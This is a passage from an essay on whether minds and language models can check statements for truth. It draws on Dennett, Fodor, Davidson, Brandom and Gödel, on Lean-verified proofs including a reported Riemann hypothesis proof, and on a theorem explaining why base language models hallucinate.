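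Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, takes an example from the brain scientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to people, have nerve circuits that react strongly to patterns with left-right symmetry. Before there were buildings, almost nothing looked like that except another animal facing you. When the circuit reacts, a fish prepares to flee, much as it would if it had understood that something was looking at it, but nothing in the fish tests whether a predator is there. The fish will sometimes flee from a harmless shape, but a slower and more careful detector might get it eaten.

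Dennett also describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same metal stock, so standard machines can't tell the two coins apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but in Panama it is correct and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

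Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the machine. Suppose someone moves Jones, without his knowing it, to a planet where the animals look just like horses but belong to another species. Jones sees one and thinks "horse", as he would at home. Fodor, Searle and others answer that Jones's thought, unlike the machine's state, has a definite meaning that doesn't derive from anyone's purposes. Philosophers call this original intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Dennett replies that evolution built us to preserve our genes, much as an engineer might build a robot to guard a sleeper for four centuries, so the meaning of our thoughts is derived too.

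The dispute about borrowed meaning matters less here than it may seem, because even if Jones's thought does mean "horse" and is therefore false, he can't find that out by examining the thought.

### The formality condition

The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar view from psychology. His 1980 paper on what he called methodological solipsism, which appears in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, starts from the theory that thinking is computation on mental representations. A computation can respond only to the form of those representations, which Fodor compares to their shape. He calls this the formality condition. It excludes any operation that depends on truth, reference or meaning. Formal operations need not be syntactic, since rotating a picture in your mind is a formal operation although a picture has no syntax.

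Fodor concluded that a psychology that satisfies the formality condition can study belief but not knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so whether a person knows that it is raining, or only believes it, depends partly on the weather.

Fodor pictures the mind as a computer that reads and writes on a tape, and the senses as "oracles" that write on the same tape. The computer responds to the marks, and it would respond identically if a demon with a typewriter had made them. His real-life example is a program by Terry Winograd, which he calls "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The program simulated stacking blocks, kept track of where they had been, and discussed its work in something close to English. Winograd had set up its memory as it would have been if the blocks existed, so all of its beliefs (if it had any) were false.

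It is easy to take too much from this. Let W be the weather, S the marks that Anna's eyes write, and B the belief she forms. The formality condition amounts to

P(B | S, W) = P(B | S)

or, in words, once the marks are fixed, the weather makes no further difference to the belief. But the weather can still make a great deal of difference to the marks. Suppose it rains on a fifth of the occasions when Anna looks out, her eyes write "wet" on 95 percent of the rainy occasions and 2 percent of the dry ones, and she believes it is raining whenever they write "wet". Then her belief is true about 92 percent of the times she has it. If the demon typed "wet" without regard to the weather, it would be true 20 percent of the time, and nothing in the processing would differ. Her mind has no access to truth in Fodor's sense, and her beliefs are nevertheless mostly true, because of how her eyes work.

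The same equation holds for a language model if S is the text so far and B is the next token. Step 3 of the argument is persuasive largely because the model's calculation is the same whatever the weather. If Fodor is right, Anna's calculation is also the same whatever the weather, given her nerve signals. Anna and the model differ in how S depends on W. Anna's eyes make her nerve signals depend closely on the weather, while the text given to a bare model may have no connection with today's weather.

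Fodor meant the condition as advice on how to do psychology and did not infer that people are unreliable. He also became less attached to it, though *It Is What You Think* describes him as still only partly recovered from methodological solipsism after 1994. But the equation depends only on the assumption that the world affects a belief through nerve signals, not on the rest of his theory.

### How form can keep hold of truth

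If minds respond only to form, their frequent success needs explaining. Logic gives part of the explanation, because some formal rules preserve truth, as the clerk's reasoning rule did for sentences about rain. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, sums this up as "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". (Haugeland uses "semantic engine" for a formal system with this property, so in his sense a syntactic engine can be a semantic one.)

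Haugeland imagines a machine that prints strings of digits and arithmetic signs. The strings are gibberish when read in the ordinary way, but the meanings of the fifteen symbols can be swapped in over a trillion ways, and one of these makes every string a true equation. If the machine prints 7401 and pauses, the next symbol would be hard to guess from the form alone. Under the right reading, 7 means nine, 4 means minus, 0 means six and 1 means equals, so the next symbol must be the one that means three.

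Haugeland used his example to explain why we prefer an interpretation that makes the machine's output true. The example also shows why representing facts might help a language model predict text, because someone who knows the facts can sometimes predict symbols that are very hard to predict from their patterns. This applies only partly to ordinary text, because people, unlike the machine, sometimes write things that are false.

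Haugeland also argues that logic can do little by itself outside mathematics. Rules that preserve truth need true sentences to start from, and for beliefs about the weather those sentences have to come through the senses. He therefore requires that what a system's sense organs write be generally correct. If we read a symbol as "Lo, a flaming giraffe" but it appeared whenever a rabbit ran by, we should suspect that we had misread it. Most human reasoning also uses rules of thumb that don't guarantee truth. A chess program that never gives up its queen for a pawn will follow its rule perfectly and still miss the occasional brilliant sacrifice. People can likewise reach a false belief without making any mistake that a check of their steps would reveal.

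### Whether anything but a belief can support a belief

Donald Davidson denied that we can compare beliefs with reality, for a reason unrelated to computers. His *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983) argues roughly as follows.

1. To justify a belief is to give a reason for it.
2. A reason has to imply the belief or make it likely, and only something that can itself be true or false can do that.
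3. A sensation, such as a patch of grey or a drumming noise, is neither true nor false.
4. So a sensation can cause a belief but can't justify it, and only another belief can.

On this view, when Anna looks out of the window, the sight causes her to believe the street is wet, and that belief supports her belief that it is raining. She has compared one belief with another. Touching the pavement would only give her a third belief.

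Davidson rejected scepticism, arguing that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because we can work out what people mean only by supposing that their simplest beliefs are generally about whatever causes them. A belief that fits well with the rest is therefore probably true. Critics have doubted that most beliefs must be true, and the argument would be hard to apply to a language model, because the immediate causes of a bare model's states are pieces of text and rarely the things the text is about.

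John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that if beliefs answered only to other beliefs, the world would not constrain them. He rejects step 3, at least for perception. In McDowell's view, Anna sees *that the street is wet*, rather than receiving a grey patch and then interpreting it. Her experience has the kind of content a belief has, so it can be a reason. It isn't yet a belief, because she can decline to accept it, as people do with optical illusions. When all goes well, McDowell says, she takes in the fact itself.

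This restores a direct connection between mind and world, but it doesn't quite give Anna a test for truth. If a film crew is hosing down the street, she may have an experience she can't tell apart from seeing rain. McDowell accepts this, and insists only that when she does see rain, the possibility of such an error does not reduce her experience to mere appearance. He may well be right, but Anna still can't tell from the experience alone whether she is seeing rain, so she needs further evidence, such as whether there are hoses nearby.

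Reliabilists reject step 1. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) holds, with some refinements, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give a reason. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, and a small child can use it without being able to defend what she believes. The usual objection is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no idea that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and many people feel that he is not justified in believing this.

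They may be right about justification, but Norman's belief is true, and if he says what he believes, he will remain truthful about the President's whereabouts for as long as his power works, without testing anything. So truthfulness does not in principle require the speaker to test what he says, and step 2 fails in its strong sense. But Norman has no way to notice if his power stops working. This is a real weakness, and the weak reading of step 2 would lead us to expect it.

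### A second copy of the newspaper

Even if nobody can step outside their beliefs to check them, some checks must still be better than others. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who isn't sure when a train leaves and tries to confirm the time by picturing the timetable page. This helps only if the mental picture can itself be checked. Otherwise, he says, it is like buying several copies of the same morning paper to confirm that its reports are true.

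Wittgenstein was arguing about whether a language could be private to one person, but the newspaper has a more general lesson, and a little probability theory makes it exact. If one report, r₁, has already said that something happened, a second report, r₂, that agrees with it changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(r₂ | r₁, it happened) / P(r₂ | r₁, it didn't)

If a newspaper gets nine out of ten yes-or-no stories right, a reader who thought a story as likely to be true as false should put the odds that it is true at 9 to 1 after reading one copy. A second copy of the same paper will agree whether or not the story is true, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. An equally accurate rival that sent its own reporter would agree nine times in ten if the story is true and one time in ten if it is false. Its agreement is therefore nine times as likely if the story is true, which raises the odds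 to 81 to 1. If the rival copies the first paper half the time, it is only partly independent. Its agreement is then about 1.7 times as likely if the story is true, which raises the odds to only about 16 to 1.

A useful check must be able to disagree with a statement, and must be more likely to do so when the statement is false. A coin toss is independent of the newspaper and will go against it half the time, but it does so equally often for true and false stories, so the result is no evidence of whether a story is true.

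A second copy can still show whether a smudge made you misread the first. Similarly, checking your words against your intention can show that you misstated what you meant, but not whether what you meant is true.

Suppose Anna, on the train, wonders whether she locked the front door. She remembers turning the key. Recalling the same memory again gives her no new evidence, however vivid it is. Remembering that she put her umbrella down to free a hand is slightly better evidence, because she might have remembered that even if she had forgotten turning the key, though she may be thinking of yesterday. If a neighbour goes over and tries the handle, Anna gets something much closer to an independent check.

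At a temperature near zero, a language model asked the same question in two separate conversations will give essentially the same answer both times, so the repetition adds no evidence that the answer is true. At a higher temperature the answers may differ. If they do, and the question has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so repetition can reveal some errors. But both answers are drawn from the same set of probabilities, and a model can give the same false answer nine times in ten. Agreement shows how strongly the model favors an answer. It is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model tends to be right about the answers it strongly favors, and someone has to compare those answers with the facts to find that out. Another company's model may not provide an independent check, since it may have learned from the same sources.

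### Asking yourself whether you believe it

People sometimes pause before speaking to ask themselves whether they believe what they are about to say. Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that they usually answer by considering the world rather than by inspecting their own minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things you would if asked whether there will be one, such as alliances, weapons and the attitudes of governments. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief.

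Evans's observation implies that sincerity is easier than one might expect, because to say what you believe about the weather, you need only say how the weather seems to you. It also implies that asking yourself "Do I really believe this?" will only repeat your first answer if you go over the same evidence in the same way. The question helps when the pause reminds you of evidence you had left out, as when Anna stops and remembers the sprinkler, but the benefit then comes from that evidence rather than from looking inward.

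The observation doesn't cover every case. A man may weigh the statistics, conclude that flying is safe, and still refuse to board a plane. His friends may be better judges of what he believes than he is. "How sure are you?" may also be a different sort of question, since people might judge their confidence partly by how easily the answer came to them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues find no inner signal behind a model's "I'm not sure", but by Evans's account a person who says "I think so" hasn't necessarily consulted an inner signal either. She has considered the question itself, though, so her answers to "Do you believe it?" and "Is it so?" will normally match. A model is trained on many human replies to both questions. It could in principle answer the second by drawing on what it has stored about the subject and the first by imitating how people talk about their opinions. If its answers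 differed as a result, that would be a good reason to distrust what it writes about its own beliefs.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Robert Brandom places the test entirely outside the individual. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he defends inferentialism, the theory that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, that is, from what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment. When Anna says that it is raining, she commits herself to the claim that the street is getting wet and becomes answerable to anyone who objects. Each participant in a conversation keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say.

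Brandom contrasts a person with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be very reliable, but it makes no claim, because it can't conclude that the thing is coloured or see that being red rules out being green. This is a reply of sorts to the reliabilists, since Brandom thinks reliability alone isn't enough to make something a judgment.

Anna does not have to test her statement before she makes it. She is entitled to it until someone gives a reason for doubt. If her brother points out that the street is dry, she has to explain that or take the statement back. This fits ordinary conversation much better than the idea that speakers inspect each sentence in turn. A whole community might agree on something false, so Brandom tries to avoid identifying truth with agreement. In his account, everyone who keeps score distinguishes what others take to be so from what is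 so, and can apply that distinction to the whole community.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose Brandom's theory as the right account of meaning for language models. They argue that it suits the models because it starts from the norms of a linguistic practice and so avoids the question of whether a model has intentions. They reject the rival theory that meaning consists in truth conditions because it would make a model's output meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, for their own reasons, accept that the output is meaningless, so finding this counterintuitive can't settle the matter.

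Arai and Tsugawa also develop a "consensus theory of truth" for models, which relies partly on training from human feedback. The details of that training show what sort of consensus it is. People compare pairs of answers to a question x, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

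Here y₊ is the answer people preferred, y₋ is the one they liked less, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, L is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, L is about 1.31, and training will push the preferred answer's score above the other's, whether or not that answer is true. If most raters like the false answer that we use a tenth of our brains, the reward model will learn to score it higher, and the language model will learn to give it.

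A consensus theory has trouble explaining what is wrong with that outcome, and Brandom's own theory does not require one. The comparison also leaves out the most useful part of his account, which is that speakers have to respond to objections. Raters judge only during training, whereas Anna has to respond when her brother objects to what she has just said. Chatbots do respond to objections, with reasons or apologies, but to count as playing Brandom's game, a model would have to accept good objections and reject bad ones. Experiments can test whether it does. Arai and Tsugawa themselves see a tension between a theory built on explicit reasons and a network that works numerically.

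### Searle on what brains have

Searle would object to the starting premise that the brain is a syntactic engine. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argues that physics alone does not give anything a syntax, because physical states count as symbols only when somebody treats them as symbols. He suggests that, on a loose enough interpretation, the molecules in the wall behind him are running a word processor. In his view, a brain works without anyone interpreting it. Its chemistry produces understanding much as the stomach's chemistry produces digestion, and simulating either process on a computer would not produce the understanding or the digestion.

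In a 1990 *Scientific American* article, Searle still allowed that other machines might think, but he has never been able to say what causal powers they would need beyond whatever powers enable brains to think. Having causal powers does not in itself distinguish brains from computers either. *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down* points out that a computer also needs physical parts whose basic operations are not syntactic.

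The philosopher Fred Dretske made a related point, that computers have no access to the meaning of their own symbols. Dennett replies that Dretske conflates a state having a meaning for a creature with the creature being able to recognise that meaning. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food, though the chick surely doesn't know this.

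Even if Searle is right that brains understand because of powers that no program has, Jones has those powers and is still wrong about the animals in the field. The powers would explain how a statement comes to mean something to the person who makes it, but they would not supply evidence about whether it is true.

### What remains of the distinction

If the arguments of Dennett, Fodor and Davidson succeed, nobody has the test that step 1 describes, as long as "test" means comparing a statement directly with a fact. People and machines both respond to signals, so step 3 can't rule out a model's truthfulness merely because the model works on form. Models may still be unreliable, just as a thermometer that responds only to physical conditions may be broken. The contrast between people and models then depends on how closely each system's inputs follow the world, how many independent routes those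 inputs come by, whether anything makes the system revise, and whether anyone can hold it to what it has said. People do well on most of these because they have several senses, memories from different occasions, and other people who contradict them. A bare model has only the text in front of it and what it retains from training.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) warns against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because training rewarded a model for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The same bad argument could be made about people. Natural selection favoured brains that left more descendants, but it does not follow that leaving descendants is all a brain does when a person reads an encyclopedia.

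If the arguments fail, the distinction survives but covers less than its defenders need. Suppose McDowell is right and Anna, at her window, perceives the fact itself that it is raining. Then she has something that a text predictor, and perhaps even a computer with a camera, lacks. But she has it for little beyond the street outside, so it doesn't help her with Fermat's Last Theorem, the year of Orwell's birth or who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. She gets most such things right without having perceived the facts.

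## Mathematical results on form, truth and error

Mathematicians have used proofs to establish truths about infinitely many numbers, without perceiving the facts of arithmetic as Anna perceives rain. Anyone who knows the rules can check a proof by its form, and logicians have worked out when such a check guarantees truth and what it leaves out. A more recent theorem, about learning from examples, gives conditions under which a program that imitates text must produce some falsehoods. People have used both kinds of result to argue that machines face limits in principle, and those arguments depend on exactly what each result assumes.

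### How a check of form can certify truth

The clerk who knew nothing about rain had one rule of reasoning, which lets you write down B if you have A and (A → B). A derivation is a list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows by the rule from two earlier sentences. A system is sound if every sentence derivable from true premises is true.

The meaning of the arrow ensures that the clerk's one rule never leads from true sentences to a false one, so the system is sound. If a derivation from true premises contained a false sentence, the first such sentence would have to follow by the rule from true sentences earlier in the list, which cannot happen.

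Completeness is the converse. A system is complete if it has a derivation for every sentence that must be true whenever the premises are. The clerk's system fails this test. The sentence (p → p) is true whatever p means, but without premises the clerk can't write down anything at all. Logicians repair this with axioms, which are sentences that anyone may write down at any point. Two patterns do most of the work:

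- (A → (B → A))
- ((A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

No sentence of the first pattern can be false. It would need A to be true and (B → A) to be false, and the second of these requires A to be false. Going through the eight combinations of true and false gives the same result for the second pattern. The clerk can now derive (p → p) in five lines:

1. (p → ((p → p) → p)), by the first pattern.
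2. ((p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p))), by the second pattern.
3. ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)), by the rule from lines 1 and 2.
4. (p → (p → p)), by the first pattern.
5. (p → p), by the rule from lines 4 and 3.

Adding one more pattern, (((A → B) → A) → A), makes the system complete. In 1929 the logician Kurt Gödel proved completeness for a much richer logic, which includes "all" and "some" and in which mathematicians can write nearly all their work.

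The five lines can be checked just by comparing shapes. The proof of soundness mentions truth, so someone who understands the symbols has to give it, but only once for the whole system. After that, a clerk or a machine can certify any number of sentences without understanding any of them. A process that handles only form can therefore certify that sentences are true, provided that the axioms are true and the rules are sound.

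### The Riemann hypothesis

The clerk's modern counterpart is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular one among mathematicians. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI systems began to write formal proofs in days.

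The most famous case so far concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1 it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would show that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It came as about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

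A day later the Lean community certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions that the proof meets:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others in different programming languages.

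The number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that also looked for hidden assumptions and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the proof uses and found no errors.

Machines settled conditions 2, 3 and 4, which are matters of form. Condition 1 concerns what people mean by "the Riemann hypothesis", so for that the community relied on a definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that number theorists had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, so nobody had tailored the statement to fit the proof.

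### What people still have to judge

A formal statement can easily differ from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a plausible-looking two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false, and so has no valid proof, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

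The opposite and more dangerous mistake is to prove the wrong statement correctly. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the sum to equal the even number, his version requires only that the sum minus the even number be zero. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for 20 because 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, since the statement does follow from the axioms, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 even numbers counted, only one, the number 6, is the sum of 3 and 3.

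This is a check against intention, the same sort that Anna makes when she asks whether she said "raining" or "draining". It can be hard. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that a machine managed to prove it. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 results in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not even state the main theorem of the paper it belongs to. (OpenAI had not said that it did.)

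In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system can turn a written proof into a Lean proof that follows a different argument, and that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If so, readers can't use the Lean proof to judge the written argument, though it still establishes the theorem as long as the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. This result covers all possible texts, however, and mathematicians need to settle the meaning of one statement at a time.

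People must also judge whether the checker is reliable. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with help from AI, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a programming mistake in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Someone soon reduced it to a short proof of a plainly false statement. A separate checker called nanoda should have caught it, but a week-old version accepted it too, because of an unrelated mistake. Two checkers written by different programmers are unlikely to make the same error by accident, but that is less reassuring if a person or program has looked for an argument that gets past both. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

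A certificate also doesn't explain anything. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still assumed thirteen steps of the argument without proof. By 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had cut the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it. So for a time even experts accepted the Riemann hypothesis roughly as most people accept Fermat's Last Theorem, without understanding the proof.

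### Gödel's gap between true and provable

Soundness ensures that whatever a good system proves is true. In 1931 Gödel showed that the reverse fails for arithmetic. Let F be a formal system that can prove the ordinary facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and whose proofs a program can check. Suppose that F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The argument, in outline, is this:

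1. Give every sentence and every proof a code number. Checking a proof is then a calculation, and a sentence of arithmetic can express that one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another.
2. Construct a sentence G that is true if and only if F has no proof of G.
3. Suppose F did have a proof of G. Some number would code it, and F could prove this by calculation. But that amounts to proving the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent.
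4. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't make the system complete, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable truth. This is consistent with Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which shows that logic can derive everything that follows from a set of axioms. The incompleteness theorem shows that no set of axioms a program can recognise implies all the truths of arithmetic.

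A second theorem follows with little extra work. The four steps are reasoning about numbers, and F can reproduce them, so F proves the sentence "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that F is consistent, the clerk's rule would give G, which F cannot prove. Hence no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Lean's developers ran into this limit when they tried to build a checker that nobody would have to take on trust. Their checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. But the proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One could prove that from a stronger theory, but then the stronger theory's consistency would be in question. Mathematicians trust set theory mainly because they have used it for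 a century without finding a contradiction.

### Whether people can see what no program can prove

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (from 1989) argued that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds do something no program can.

1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the truths of arithmetic that I am able to establish.
2. F has no proof of its own sentence G.
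3. But I can see that G is true.
4. So F doesn't match what I can establish, and neither does any other system.

This argument would support a version of the claim that people test statements for truth in a way machines can't if it worked, but step 3 has a problem. Gödel's reasoning shows me that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F proves this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, I must first know that F is consistent. I may well have good reason to think a short list of axioms about whole numbers is consistent. But the F in this argument has to match everything a mathematician can ever establish. It might be enormously complicated, she might not know which system it is, and she would have no evident way to tell whether it contains a contradiction.

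Mathematicians have been wrong about whether their own methods are sound. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on principles of logic that seemed obvious until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Penrose argued that nobody could do mathematics while seriously doubting that their own methods are sound. Even if he is right, Frege did not doubt his principles, and they were inconsistent.

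In *Human verifications*, the psychologists Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2023) ask whether a program could judge truth as people do. They recount that Gödel declared "Vitalism is correct" after hearing the biologist Sydney Brenner argue in 1972 that living things work by algorithms. In one of their experiments, people saw a picture of a car that had taken one of two roads, and judged a sentence such as "You arrived at Exeter or at Perth". When the car had reached one city and the road to the other was open, 77 percent chose "true and it couldn't have been false". When a barrier blocked the other road, only 35 percent did, though in standard logic the sentence is true in both cases. The participants were considering what might have happened as well as what did. A program that compares a model of the sentence with a model of the journey gives verdicts of the same kinds.

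So some human judgments of truth that go beyond standard logic are still computable, though, as Johnson-Laird and colleagues say, no finite set of observations could show that all are. Their treatment of Gödel's sentence, G, is less convincing. They point out that you can verify "Clicking this icon stops the computation" without knowing why it is true, and suggest that the same goes for G. But you verify the sentence about the icon by clicking, and no such test exists for G, which is true only if none of infinitely many possible proofs proves it. The better reply is that a person and a program can both derive "if F is consistent, then G", and both need some further reason to believe that F is consistent.

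They also write that GPT-4 does not verify its assertions, and that its makers can't excuse this by claiming that no algorithm could. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would apply only to sentences like G. A program could still be right about every theorem in the textbooks and about everyday facts such as rain and birthdays.

### Why an imitator of text makes mistakes

Birthdays can't be proved from axioms, so a language model has to learn them from examples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* opens with one of its authors, Adam Kalai, asking an open-weight model for his birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

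The theorem that he and his three co-authors prove concerns base models and needs the following terms.

- V is the set of valid statements that might plausibly appear, and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p(x) is the probability of statement x in the source from which the training text comes. The theorem assumes that this source contains no errors at all.
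- p̂(x) is the probability that the trained model produces x.
- err is the total probability that the model produces something in E.

Now imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements come from p and are valid, and the other half are errors picked evenly from E. Somebody answers the quiz by reading off the model's probabilities, accepting x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The share of wrong answers is err_iiv. Let A be the set of all statements that this method accepts. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements in A and how often the source does, |p̂(A) − p(A)|. The theorem is

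err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof covers the two ways of getting a quiz question wrong, one of which is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the method accepts it only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other way is to reject a valid statement. If the rejected valid statements have a total probability r in the source, they make up r/2 of the quiz. By the definition of δ, the model must produce rejected statements at least r − δ of the time. It produces rejected statements that are valid at most |V|/|E| of the time, because there are at most |V| valid statements and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|. The other rejected statements are errors, so the model produces these errors at least r − |V|/|E| − δ of the time. Adding the two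 cases gives the theorem.

Suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, but the training sample happens to include only 60 of them. The model learns those 60 and spreads its guesses for the other 40 evenly over the year. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is 1/364. Reading off the model's probabilities, we would reject every statement about the 40 people, including the true ones. The true ones are 40 percent of half the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.20. If δ is 0.02, then

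err ≥ 2 × 0.20 − 1/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.38

In this simple case δ is actually zero, which raises the bound to 0.397. This is just below the model's true error rate, which is 0.399 because the model guesses for 40 people and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The argument works only if δ is small, and there is reason to expect this after pretraining. If the model produced statements in A too often or too rarely, training could still bring it closer to the text with a very simple change, multiplying all their probabilities by a single factor. δ therefore roughly measures poor calibration, like the gap between how often a forecaster predicts rain and how often it rains. In OpenAI's own tests, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after further training.

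### Facts that appear only once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text indicates how many facts of that kind are missing from it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear just once, Kalai and his co-authors expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

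The facts the model saw only once are evidence of how much is missing from its training data. The result does not imply that the model gets those facts wrong, and it may remember them perfectly.

The exact version subtracts some corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a sample of N examples. With a million examples this is nearly 12 percentage points, over half of that fifth. With a hundred million it is about 1.5 points, so the rule is informative only for large samples. It also applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary too, but it appears so often that models rarely get it wrong.

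Some mistakes occur even when no information is missing. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter got the right answer, 1.

### Ways around the bound

The theorem does not show that language models must hallucinate. A program with a table of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, never says anything false. The bound does not constrain this program because it imitates the text poorly. It says "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing, so δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative. The bound does constrain base models because their training rewards imitation, but developers can train a model further for something else.

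Kalai and his co-authors think developers have mostly trained language models for the wrong thing. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know".

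Their remedy is to announce a confidence level t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Someone whose chance of being right is q can then expect

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points, and a random birthday loses nearly 9 on average. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

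A high err_iiv forces errors, but a low one doesn't prevent them. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 1 percent and divides the other 99 percent evenly among the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date gets about 0.272 percent, just under the threshold of 1/364, or about 0.275 percent. The quiz method therefore accepts the right date and rejects all the others, yet the model outputs a wrong date 99 times in 100. A liar is in much the same position, able to tell true from false but saying what is false. This case is extreme, with a δ of 0.99. When the quiz score is perfect, err can't exceed δ, so a model that both separates true from false and is calibrated in this sense will produce true statements. The quiz is also something a person does with the model's probabilities from outside, and the theorem doesn't show whether anything inside the model uses them.

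### Whether the theorem is about machines

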